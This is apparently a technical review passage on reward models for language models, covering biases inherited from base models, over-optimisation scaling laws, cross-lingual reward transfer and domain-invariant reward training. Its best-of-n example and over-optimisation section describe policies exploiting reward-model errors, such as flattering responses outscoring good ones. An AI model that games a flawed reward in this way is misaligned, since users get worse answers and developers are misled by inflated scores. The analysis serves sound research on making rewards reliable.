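Some of the shortcuts that probes reveal come from preference labels, but others may predate the labels. Developers usually make a reward model by fine-tuning a large language model, called the base model here. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) notes that the base model supplies the understanding of language that scoring requires. The base model has already learned to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, so text prediction is also a source task, and it comes before any task with preference labels. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) listed the base model's effect on the reward model as an open question.

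### Text prediction as a source task

Learning to predict text resembles inverse reinforcement learning, with writers as the experts and their text as the demonstrations. If writers choose tokens the way an entropy-regularised expert chooses actions, then

$$\pi(y \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,y)/\alpha},$$

where s is the text so far, y is the next token, Q is the total reward the writer can expect after choosing y, and α is the weight on the entropy bonus. The log probability of a token is then Q/α minus a constant that depends only on s. A language model's probabilities would thus contain an estimate of what the writers were trying to achieve, but people write for many reasons, and few of them are demonstrating how an assistant should answer.

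When developers use these log probabilities directly as a reward, a token with a probability of 0.5 gets a reward of −0.69 and one with a probability of 0.01 gets −4.6. Training therefore favours the most predictable text, which *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls a triviality bias.

An ordinary reward model uses a scoring layer instead of log probabilities, so a bias towards common words could persist only in its internal features. Christian found in 2025 that reward models overvalue frequent tokens, which may be an example of this. More frequent words earned significantly higher scores in all ten reward models when the prompt asked for the best thing ever, and in seven when it asked for the worst. Positive words are also more common in English, and when Christian adjusted for this, the effect remained in only two models for "best" but in eight for "worst". Christian suggests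 that the bias leaked from pretraining but does not test this.

### Ten reward models and two lists of words

That result comes from exhaustive token search. A researcher takes a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", has the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, and sorts the tokens by score. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, and 256,000 for Gemma 2, Google's family. The search is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token answer because it tests every token instead of a sample.

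The same developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across all ten models, the choice of base model alone explained 27% of the variance in how similarly they ranked tokens. But when Christian also accounted for each model's position on the RewardBench leaderboard, the base model's contribution was only marginally significant.

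Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the difference more systematically in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used two categories from psychology that already had a validated dictionary. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships with others, with words such as "family" and "friendship". The researchers recorded how ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2, ranked 263 of these words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst. Each half combined three adjectives, three scopes ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of requesting a single word.

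On the question about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the question about the worst thing. This reversal matters because a model that gave certain words high scores regardless of the question would have favoured them both times.

The averages for the two families differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43), so the families overlap a great deal. If both sets of ranks followed bell curves of equal width, a random value from the family with the higher average would exceed one from the other about 61% of the time. Communion words even outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens of the Llama-based models, by an average of 3.7 to 2.3. The figures for the Gemma-based models were 5 and 0.

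A second dictionary, which covers five moral themes, gave less consistent results. When the prompts asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed clearly when the prompts asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same model family ranked the words higher under both questions, which looks more like a tendency to score those words highly than a difference in values.

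This first comparison can't isolate the effect of the base model, because the researchers did not train the reward models themselves, and the models also differ in size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Differences between developers are less of a concern, since three of the five developers built models on both families.

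### The same difference in the language models' own probabilities

If the difference comes from the base models, it should be visible before any reward training. Christian and colleagues calculated the probabilities that two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. The pattern matched that of the reward models, including the reversal for negative prompts.

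The difference appeared both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the versions that were only pretrained. The result from the pretrained versions is more important because developers often use preference labels during instruction training, so a difference found only in the instruction-trained versions could have come from those labels.

The researchers then expressed the gap between the two language models as a reward. The earlier formula for training with a drift penalty multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. Solving it for r gives the implicit reward that would turn model 1 into model 2:

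$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x).$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and c(x) is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking of answers. This works even if model 2 wasn't trained from model 1.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, with the invented probabilities below, and β is 1.

| | "Love" | "Freedom" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under Gemma | 0.8 | 0.2 |
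| Probability under Llama | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Implicit reward from Gemma to Llama | −0.47 | 0.92 |
| Reward weighted by average probability | −0.31 | 0.32 |

Multiplying Gemma's 0.8 by exp(−0.47) gives 0.5, and multiplying its 0.2 by exp(0.92) also gives 0.5, so the reward converts Gemma's probabilities into Llama's. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 1.39 between the two rewards means an 80% preference for "Freedom", even though Llama itself gives the two words equal probability. An implicit reward therefore describes how one model differs from another, not which word either model is more likely to produce.

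The weighted score in the last row of the table keeps extremely unlikely tokens from ranking high. If a meaningless token has a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama, its log ratio is 6.9, which would put it far above "Freedom" even though neither model would ever produce it. Christian and colleagues multiply each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, which reduces such scores to almost zero. To check the method, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority. When the prompts were in the training format, those ten words had the highest weighted scores.

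In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score among the more than 85,000 tokens they share, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a symbol for bold text. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of various sizes. These pairings are not fully independent, since they combine only seven Llama models with three Gemma models and all use the same prompt.

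The gap generally grew with model size. The score gives more weight to likely tokens, so it also rises if larger models merely concentrate more probability on a single answer, even if their values are no more distinct.

An implicit reward also does not necessarily predict how an ordinary reward model will behave. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares the two kinds of reward model, trained from the same language model on the same data. The implicit reward models, which compute scores from token probabilities, relied more on superficial features of individual tokens and often generalised worse than the ordinary ones, which have a separate scoring layer. Testing whether a base model's bias reaches the scoring layer therefore requires training reward models.

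### Training on the same labels from different starting points

Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with the same preference pairs, loss and training settings for both. They used either the roughly 77,000 pairs in the Skywork dataset or samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback dataset. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search on every saved version.

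On Skywork, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved versions. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The ranks stabilised about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained.

The choice of dataset made little difference, but more data helped. Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. That figure does not apply to other base models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model did not narrow at all with training on Skywork, and it persisted at 106,000 pairs.

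Two more reward models, which other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, still differed strikingly from each other. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases.

Because the labels and settings were the same, these experiments are strong evidence that the starting model caused the difference, but they do not show which part of it was responsible. Llama and Gemma differ in pretraining text, size, vocabulary and instruction training, and identical settings may suit one better than the other. The comparison over the course of training also uses only one prompt and one run for each condition, so it does not show how much the gap would vary between runs.

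Testing one-word answers may exaggerate how well a bias survives. People rarely compare "love" with "freedom" as complete answers, so training on their preferences may barely change the ranking of single words while changing the scores of ordinary responses much more. Christian and colleagues cite earlier searches for high-scoring answers of several tokens, which showed similar patterns. But those searches built strings to maximise the score, and the resulting strings, many of them full of emoji, are little closer to a chatbot's responses.

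### Related experiments on language models

Two other experiments swapped starting models and training data, though neither measured reward models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment more favourably when its description mentions 90% survival instead of 10% mortality. They trained the language models OLMo-7B and T5-11B separately on each model's instruction data, repeating each combination with three random seeds. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The repeated runs showed little random variation between seeds, which makes this better evidence than a single comparison.

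Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied politeness. In one scenario, someone who has baked a bad cake asks how it tasted, and the language model has to choose between answers such as "terrible" and "not amazing". From many such choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model placed on being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two preference datasets with two algorithms, giving eight combinations.

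The datasets had the expected effects. For example, Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness labels led to more weight on kindness than UltraFeedback did. Qwen still placed more weight on being informative than Llama did, under both datasets and both algorithms. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training, and the two models did not converge, much like the reward models trained on Skywork.

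The Qwen results show how little a word list can predict about behaviour. The Qwen-based reward model favoured words about relationships more than the Llama-based one did, but in the politeness test Qwen generally put less weight than Llama on kindness. The two experiments used different sizes of Qwen and measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. But a developer who chose Qwen for a counselling service because it scores "love" highly could end up with a model that puts less weight on kindness than Llama does. All three model families in the reward-model experiments date from 2024, and newer models may be biased in different directions.

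### When a difference in values becomes an error

A base model's preference for communion words is harmful only if it makes the reward model disagree with people on the target task. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to responses that stress independence, while users on the target task care only about quality. If the better response would otherwise lead by 2 points, it still wins by at least 1.5. If it would lead by 0.3 and only the other response stresses independence, the bias reverses the ranking. A small bias therefore matters mainly in close comparisons, and it might help if the users share it.

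Christian compared the ten reward models' rankings of about 7,500 people, things and ideas with 1.8 million choices by visitors to a website called EloEverything. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, a reward model ordered about 65% of pairs as the visitors did, and about 78% as another reward model did. Models from both families therefore shared much of their disagreement with people, and changing the base model would not remove the shared part. However, the visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not.

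The choice of base model affects a reward model's score on a standard accuracy test. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models on the same preference data, with a learning rate chosen separately for each. Replacing a Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size raised the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models were consistently better than Llama, but this is probably unrelated to agency and communion. Scores on some tests of general ability correlated at 0.8 or more with reward-model accuracy, so the better starting models may simply have been more capable.

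These comparisons do not show that pretraining as a whole causes negative transfer. Showing that would require a comparison with a reward model that had no pretraining, which would have to learn language from the preference labels and would almost certainly do far worse. Testing whether one particular stage of earlier training helps is easier. Ahrabian and colleagues did this by training a reward model from each of several versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the reward models' RewardBench scores.

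| Starting model | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 53.7% | 64.7% | 79.1% | 72.9% |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 68.2% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Hermes 3 | 71.3% | 83.8% | 74.0% | 81.1% |
| Tulu 3 after training on example answers | 70.8% | 84.9% | 85.8% | 84.2% |

Hermes 3 and Tulu 3 are versions that other developers trained further. All three kinds of additional training greatly improved safety judgements. But the reward model that started from Hermes 3 was 5 points less accurate on reasoning than the one that started from the pretrained model. Since the reward models learned from the same labels, this result, on one part of the test, comes close to the formal definition of negative transfer.

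Tulu 3's later training stages are a more direct case, because the first of them used preference labels. Ahrabian and colleagues report that alignment training after the training on example answers lowered the resulting reward model's overall score by 3% to 5%, though it still scored well above one built from the pretrained version. Starting from an earlier version of a chat model, rather than the finished one, may therefore produce a better reward model.

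## Policy-training experiments: what happens when a model is optimised against a borrowed reward

Most tests of language reward models described so far measured how well the models score a fixed set of responses. Developers use reward models to change which responses people see. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Both methods favour any response that the reward model overrates, even one too rare to affect its accuracy on fixed pairs, as in the earlier example with 1,000 responses.

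### A rare mistake in best-of-n sampling

Suppose a good response is worth 1 and a poor one 0, and the reward model scores every response correctly except poor ones that open with flattery, which it scores 1.1. These flattering responses make up 0.1% of the language model's responses on the source task and 1% on the target, while 10% of its responses are good on both. Given a good response and a poor one, the reward model scores the good one higher 99.9% of the time on the source and 98.9% on the target.

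In best-of-n sampling, a flattering response wins whenever there is at least one among the n. The average worth of the winner on the target is therefore

$$0.99^n - 0.89^n,$$

the probability of drawing no flattering response minus the probability of drawing only ordinary poor ones.

| n | Flattering response wins, target | Average worth, source | Average worth, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
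| 4 | 4% | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.77 | 0.08 |

A flattering response scores only 0.1 higher than a good one, but the highest-scoring response is selected however small its lead. The best n is 44 on the source and 23 on the target, so a developer who tuned n on the source would set it too high for the target. At n = 256, the response selected on the target is worse than one picked at random, so transfer is negative even though the reward model has 98.9% accuracy on target pairs.

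### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when further gains in the learned score lower the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) without paying for human labels at every step. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters and labelled pairs of responses. Smaller reward models, the proxies, learned from these labels. As the researchers optimised policies against the proxies, the gold model's score for the policies' responses first rose and then fell.

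They tracked optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula they take from Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work on summarisation. It is about 3.2 for n = 64 and 10 for n = 60,000. Two curves fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

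Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it erodes. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning the corresponding factor is about 7.4. If n = 64 gave the best result, for example, the selected response would become worse than an unselected one only once n reached about 890,000. Optimising past the peak therefore loses some of the gain long before the result becomes worse than not using the reward model.

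This margin exists only if α is positive. If the transferred reward ranks target responses backwards, as the length-based score did when the quality signal was noisy, α is negative and quality falls from the start.

Gao and colleagues also varied the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. In their experiments, the penalty did not change the gold score at a given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, and finds that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

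How far a developer should optimise depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives an upper limit on the gain,

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K the permitted KL divergence and M the number of comparisons. The factor p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt, and serves as a rough measure of how well labels from one prompt carry over to another. With 300,000 comparisons and a p of 1%, the limit is 4.2σ, and raising K above 8.7 doesn't increase it. If p is 0.01%, the limit falls to 2.9σ and K stops mattering at 4.1. If a change of task works like a fall in p, a developer with borrowed labels should optimise less than one with the same number of target labels. But the formula assumes that the labels reflect the true reward, so it doesn't cover a mismatch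 of objectives.

In both gold-model set-ups, the proxy learns from responses like those it later scores, and the gold model both labels the pairs and scores the outcome. The curves therefore show over-optimisation on a single task. The same design could measure over-optimisation under transfer if researchers trained the proxies on one task and increased n on another. Using a different gold model for the target task would add a mismatch of objectives.

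### Rewards borrowed from another language

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on human ratings in one language, then used it to optimise a 3.7-billion-parameter language model in another. Their main task was summarisation in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. If a good summary is good in any language, switching languages changes the inputs but not the objective. The baseline was the same language model trained only on example summaries, so a win rate below 50% against this baseline is a direct sign of negative transfer.

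The table gives win rates for best-of-64, with Google's PaLM-2-L as the judge.

| Language of the reward model | German | English | Spanish | Russian | Turkish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3% | 50.8% | 63.0% | 66.7% | 63.0% | 60.4% |
| English | 56.4% | 55.5% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 67.2% | 63.1% |
| Spanish | 51.9% | 51.2% | 62.4% | 66.0% | 64.4% | 57.5% |
| Russian | 48.1% | 46.5% | 59.2% | 63.6% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
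| Turkish | 53.3% | 52.9% | 62.6% | 66.6% | 60.4% | 59.0% |
| Vietnamese | 46.5% | 48.2% | 60.0% | 65.6% | 62.1% | 58.0% |

The borrowed reward models averaged 58.8% and the same-language ones 58.7%, so there was no average transfer gap. In 17 of the 30 cross-lingual cases, the borrowed model beat the one trained on the target language. The English reward model beat the same-language model in all five other languages. It was trained on 14,031 rated summaries, compared with about 7,700 to 8,700 for each of the others, which may explain part of its lead. But the amount of data did not predict how the other languages ranked as sources.

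Wu and colleagues suggest that a language mismatch can protect against over-optimisation. If a Spanish reward model overrates certain Spanish words, a Spanish policy can learn to use them, but a Turkish policy would rarely use them. They found some support for this in a regression on word counts, which explained 65% of the variance in the reward models' scores within their own language and 63% in other languages. The difference is small, so the explanation remains tentative.

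Four of the results suggest harm, all from Russian or Vietnamese reward models used on German or English. GPT-4's judgements supported this for German, with win rates of 48.7% and 45.2%, but both English win rates were above 50%. Human judges also slightly preferred the selected English summaries. The evidence for negative transfer is therefore stronger for German, where even the German reward model barely helped.

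The optimisation method mattered as much as the reward model's source language. In human comparisons, English summaries chosen from 64 candidates using the Vietnamese reward model won 52% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the same reward model gave a win rate of 66%, against 61% with the English reward model. The Vietnamese reward model also worked much better with reinforcement learning according to both language-model judges. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning mostly picks up patterns that hold across many prompts, whereas choosing the best of 64 can also select a single response that the reward model happens to overrate.

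Accuracy on labelled summaries barely predicted these outcomes. When Wu and colleagues ranked the source languages for each target language by reward-model accuracy and by the resulting win rate, the average correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's τ) was only 0.1. Gao and colleagues did find weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal loss on test pairs were equally robust to optimisation, but those models were all trained on the same kind of data.

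Wu and colleagues found no clear relationship between win rates and KL divergence across language pairs, so they report no over-optimisation. This is weak evidence, since n was always 64 in the best-of-n tests. A reward model that helps at 64 could still do harm at a much larger n, as in the flattery example. In chatbot conversations, a Spanish reward model seemed to improve English responses more than an English one did (71% against 68% in human judgements). With 100 comparisons for each, that difference could easily be chance, and PaLM-2-L ranked the English model higher.

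### Choosing among four responses, and moving to harder tasks

Pairwise accuracy can be a poor guide to which reward model selects better responses, even when there are only four to choose from. In the UltraFeedback test described earlier, Le and colleagues compared reward models trained on two other helpfulness datasets, HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful. After plain training, the HelpSteer3 model was slightly less accurate on pairs (69.6% against 70.3%) but picked the best of four responses slightly more often. With a training method that encourages confident predictions, both models had pairwise accuracies of about 70.5%, but the HelpSteer3 model picked the best response 47.1% of the time and the Anthropic Helpful model 44.2%. Differences of one to three points may partly be chance. Le and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these rewards, and choosing from four responses applies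 little optimisation pressure, with a KL divergence of only 0.64.

Transfer from easy tasks to hard ones is attractive because people can judge easy tasks reliably. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trains an evaluator on easy tasks, then uses it on harder tasks that have no human supervision. The evaluator learns from labels for either each step of a solution or its outcome. It then ranks several attempts at a harder problem or supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

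A reward model that ranks attempts well may still work poorly in training. Liu and colleagues' survey of reward models for reasoning concludes that step-by-step reward models are often better than outcome models at selecting solutions. This advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning. Scores for individual steps tend to be noisier, and a policy can learn to exploit the errors. A developer who plans to train on harder problems should therefore test the reward model in a training run as well as on ranking.

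### Choosing among imperfect rewards

The algorithm from Huang and colleagues chooses among policies based on several borrowed rewards and a policy trained on new target labels. In each round, it generates one response from the chosen policy and one from the reference model, and a person says which is better. A fixed share α of the rounds uses ordinary learning without the borrowed rewards.

In the other rounds, the algorithm uses the policy with the highest estimated value. The estimate for a source policy includes a bonus that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of times the algorithm has tried that policy, so every source gets a trial. The estimate for the policy learned from the new target labels is deliberately low, so the algorithm switches to that policy only once the data show that it is better than the sources.

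If there are W sources and the best one has a regret of Δ, the sources help mainly during the first W²/Δ² rounds. With four sources and a Δ of 0.1, that is 1,600 rounds, ignoring constants. Later, the policy learned from target labels takes over, and total regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so a bad source can't cause lasting harm.

This guarantee requires a steady supply of target labels and the drift penalty. It also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward, that rewards are bounded, and that the candidate policies include the best one. The guarantee is weaker early on, when a cruder bound allows up to 1/α times the regret of learning without transfer. Huang and colleagues suggest α = e^(−R/β), where R is the largest reward and β is the weight on the drift penalty. For R = 1, 1/α is about 2.7 if β is 1 and about 22,000 if β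 is 0.1.

The full algorithm requires too much computation for large language models, so the researchers tested a simpler version that chooses the policy with the highest win rate against the current one. They trained an 80-million-parameter model to summarise news articles, using a larger reward model to simulate human judgements. The four borrowed rewards were two measures of similarity to a reference summary and the probabilities assigned by two larger language models. The table gives the new method's win rates against three alternatives.

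| Round of training | Against no transfer | Against using only the worst source | Against using only the best source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.1% | 53.1% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 54.5% | 49.1% |
| 3 | 54.0% | 53.3% | 50.6% |

By the third round, the method had stopped using the sources and relied on its own policy. It did about as well as a developer who knew the best source in advance. However, the test provides little evidence about whether the method protects against a harmful source. After three rounds, the method beat the worst source by about as much as it beat no transfer, which suggests the worst source did little or no damage. A stronger test would include a reward that ranks summaries backwards.

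### When small errors matter

If a score is never wrong by more than ε, any one choice based on it loses at most 2ε in quality, as in the earlier bound on regret. A small bias can still decide many of the choices. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds 0.5 to the scores of a random 10% of responses. These make up 34% of the responses that score above 3 and 45% of those that score above 4. Stricter selection therefore picks them more often, but each mistaken choice lowers quality by at most 0.5. The best of 1,000 responses has an expected quality of 3.24, so the selected response has an expected quality of at least 2.74.

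Independent random errors also reduce the gain without reversing it. Gao and colleagues show that if the true reward and the error are both Gaussian and equally variable, the true reward rises half as much as the score. In their experiments, however, the true reward fell as the score rose, so the proxies must have made errors of another kind.

The flattery example is different because the score is wrong by 1.1 on each flattering response. A small n limits the damage because most draws contain no flattering response, but stronger optimisation removes that protection. Old recordings similarly kept some robots from acting on a wrong reward.

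The same error matters more when the policy has less to gain. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, optimisation improved the gold score less, but the gap between the proxy and gold scores stayed almost the same. A borrowed reward that helped a weak chatbot could therefore fail to improve a strong one, or make it worse.

A developer can test whether optimising against a borrowed reward has made a policy worse by asking people to compare its responses with those of the original policy. About 400 independent comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish, roughly, a true win rate of 45% from one of 50%. The test has to use target prompts and the same amount of optimisation as the final product, because a reward that is safe at n = 16 may not be at n = 256.

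## Intervention experiments: does removing source-specific features repair transfer?

The experiments so far suggest several causes of poor transfer, including spurious features in the source data and training that distorts what a model had learned. A repair aimed at one of these causes also tests whether it contributes to the problem. If suppressing source-specific features improves results on the target, those features were probably part of the problem. But a repair often changes several things at once, so experiments need controls to rule out other explanations for the improvement.

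### Making source and target look alike

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, propose a method called DIAL, which uses preference labels from the source and unlabelled responses from the target. A language model turns each response into an embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers, and two small networks take this embedding as input. The first, the reward head, learns scores from the source labels in the usual way. The second, the critic, learns to give source responses higher values than target responses. The largest average difference it could achieve is

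$$W = \max_{d}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[d(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[d(z)]\Big),$$

where z is an embedding and d is the critic's output, which may change by at most 1 per unit of distance between embeddings. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the source embeddings to make them match the target ones. If all source embeddings were at 0 on a line and all target embeddings at 3, W would be 3.

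Training adjusts the language model to lower the sum of the source preference loss and a small multiple of W. As the critic finds new differences between source and target, training changes the language model to remove them. Ideally, the reward head then has to rely on features that both tasks share.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model in four settings. In the first, the labels covered English answers from Reddit, and the target was answers machine-translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. In the second, a language model had rewritten the source posts in formal English, and the target was ordinary Reddit text. The third used ten labelled examples from a safety dataset and the rest of the dataset without labels. The fourth went from short fragments of student arguments to full essays. The last row of the table shows rank correlations with human grades, and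 the others show accuracy.

| Setting | Prompted model, no preference training | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to three other languages | 0.56 | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.66 |
| Formal to ordinary text | 0.55 | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.73 |
| Ten examples to full dataset | 0.63 | 0.845 | 0.920 | 1.00 |
| Argument fragments to essays (correlation) | 0.39 | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.86 |

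DIAL closed the whole transfer gap between languages, about half of the gap in two other settings, and 14% of it for essays. In all four settings, source training had already improved on the prompted model, so there was no negative transfer for DIAL to repair.

One control gave the model the same unlabelled target text but trained it to predict that text instead of aligning the embeddings. Its average accuracy across languages was 0.62, no better than with source labels alone. Exposure to target text therefore doesn't explain DIAL's gain across languages, and the difference between source and target embeddings probably contributed to the poor transfer. For essays, the same control reached a correlation of 0.558, slightly above DIAL. Another control, which used no target data and learned to predict the preferred source responses, reached 0.562. The improvement on essays is therefore not evidence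 that alignment itself helped.

This pattern makes sense if alignment helps mainly when the inputs change. Translating or rewriting an answer leaves its label the same, and the ten safety examples came from the target dataset. The essay setting is the only one where the objective may also have changed, because a convincing paragraph of evidence and a good essay are judged by different standards.

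Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL during policy training, treating the policy's latest responses as the target after each round. On prompts that test when a chatbot should refuse, the true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model, so alignment may also help when the policy itself causes the distribution shift.

### A planted shortcut

In a more direct test, the researchers knew what the spurious feature was. Each question listed five foods, and the model had to pick the one that didn't belong. If four of the foods in every source list are fruits, "anything but fruit" is always right. On target lists with four snacks and one other food, the odd item is a fruit about a quarter of the time, and this shortcut never picks it. The other target lists contain no fruit, so the shortcut amounts to guessing among all five foods and is right 20% of the time. Its expected accuracy is therefore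 0.75 × 20% = 15%, compared with 20% for guessing on every list.

The model trained only on source labels scored 9% when transferred from fruits to snacks, and DIAL raised this to 46%. Across all 20 combinations of food categories, average accuracy rose from 32% to 56%, and every combination improved. Most of the source-trained models had learned more than the shortcut, since they averaged 32%. This is the best evidence from DIAL that suppressing source-specific features can repair transfer, though only for an artificial task with an unchanged objective.

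### Why alignment cannot repair a changed objective

Suppose the source labels come from novice cooks who prefer detailed answers, while the target users are professional chefs who prefer brief ones. In this example, two numbers represent each response.

| Response | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, for a novice | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Brief, for a novice | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
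| Detailed, for a chef | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Brief, for a chef | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

The reward model learns from the novices' labels to give the first number a positive weight. Before alignment, both responses in each pair for chefs score zero, and choosing between them at random gives 50% accuracy. After alignment, the model always scores the detailed response higher, which is wrong for every one of these pairs, so accuracy falls to zero.

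No one could detect this swap from the training data, because the model fits the source labels perfectly and the critic can no longer tell the groups apart. Matching the chefs' brief responses to the novices' detailed ones would have aligned the groups equally well and given 100% accuracy, but only labels from chefs could show which match is right. *DIRL* (2020), which concerns robots trained in simulation, calls this kind of swap "cross label matching".

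Alignment can even break a standard that both groups share. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) construct such a case in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, which we can adapt to answer lengths. Suppose everyone prefers the answer closest to 150 words, source answers have 50 to 150 words, and target answers have 150 to 250. The aligned model records only how far each answer is above or below its group's average length. This makes the two groups look identical, but longer answers are better in the source and worse in the target. A reward model that ranks every source pair correctly will therefore get every target pair wrong.

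Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that separates the possible causes of error:

$$\varepsilon_T \le \varepsilon_S + D + \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_S|f_S - f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_T|f_S - f_T|\big\}.$$

Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates on source and target, D is a distance between their inputs, and f_S and f_T are the correct labelling rules. DIAL lowers the source error and a distance of this kind, but it cannot measure the last term without target labels. Wu and Choudhury's guarantee lacks this term because they assume one true reward for both tasks. They acknowledge that their model could align the wrong groups, such as fruits with vegetables, and suggest more varied target data as a remedy.

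Alignment also causes errors when good responses are more common in one task than in the other. Suppose half of the source responses are safe but only 20% of the target ones are. A perfectly aligned classifier that makes no mistakes on the source will label half of the target responses safe, so it mislabels at least 30% of them. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) describes methods of this kind as fundamentally flawed when the proportions differ. In Zhao and colleagues' digit-recognition experiments, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving. Preference pairs partly avoid this problem because each pair contains one better and one worse response, however good the two are overall.

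### Keeping features close to the pretrained model

Le and colleagues try to prevent source-specific features from forming in the first place. Their method, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model during training and penalises the trained model for moving away from it:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda \sum_{y \in \{a,b\}} \frac{1}{k\,n_y}\sum_{t=1}^{n_y} \big\lVert h_t(y) - h_t^{\text{ref}}(y)\big\rVert^2.$$

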